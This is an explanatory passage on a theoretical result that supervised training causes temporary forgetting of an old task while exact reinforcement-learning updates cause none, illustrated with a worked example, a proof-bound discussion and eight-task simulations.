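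Suppose the correct answer to an old question is "no", and phrasings of "no" score 1 point higher on average than phrasings of "yes". Training on the new task puts the highest-scoring phrasing of "yes" 1.5 points above the "yes" average, but the highest-scoring phrasing of "no" only 0.2 above the "no" average. Measured from the "yes" average, the best "yes" now scores 1.5 and the best "no" scores 1.2, so the model answers wrongly. Reinforcement learning rewards every correct phrasing equally. If the model starts with equal scores for all phrasings of an answer, exact reinforcement-learning updates keep those scores equal.

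Liang and colleagues prove that if a model starts the new task with perfect accuracy on the old one, supervised training causes some forgetting for a limited period, while reinforcement learning causes none. The proof uses average updates over an unlimited supply of questions. It gives a lower bound on the forgetting from supervised training, which is smaller when the original weights separate the two answers more strongly. If the average questions of the two tasks are perpendicular, doubling a large separation roughly halves the bound. This agrees with the calculation for two examples, but a smaller lower bound does not prove that the model forgets less.

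In simulations with eight tasks, supervised training with average updates caused forgetting at every learning rate tested, while reinforcement learning caused none. The difference disappeared when the teachers had no preferred phrasing. The forgetting is also temporary in theory. If supervised training on the new task continues indefinitely with small enough steps, the errors on both tasks go to zero. The model recovers without seeing the old questions again because, in this setting, the new task's solution also solves the old task.
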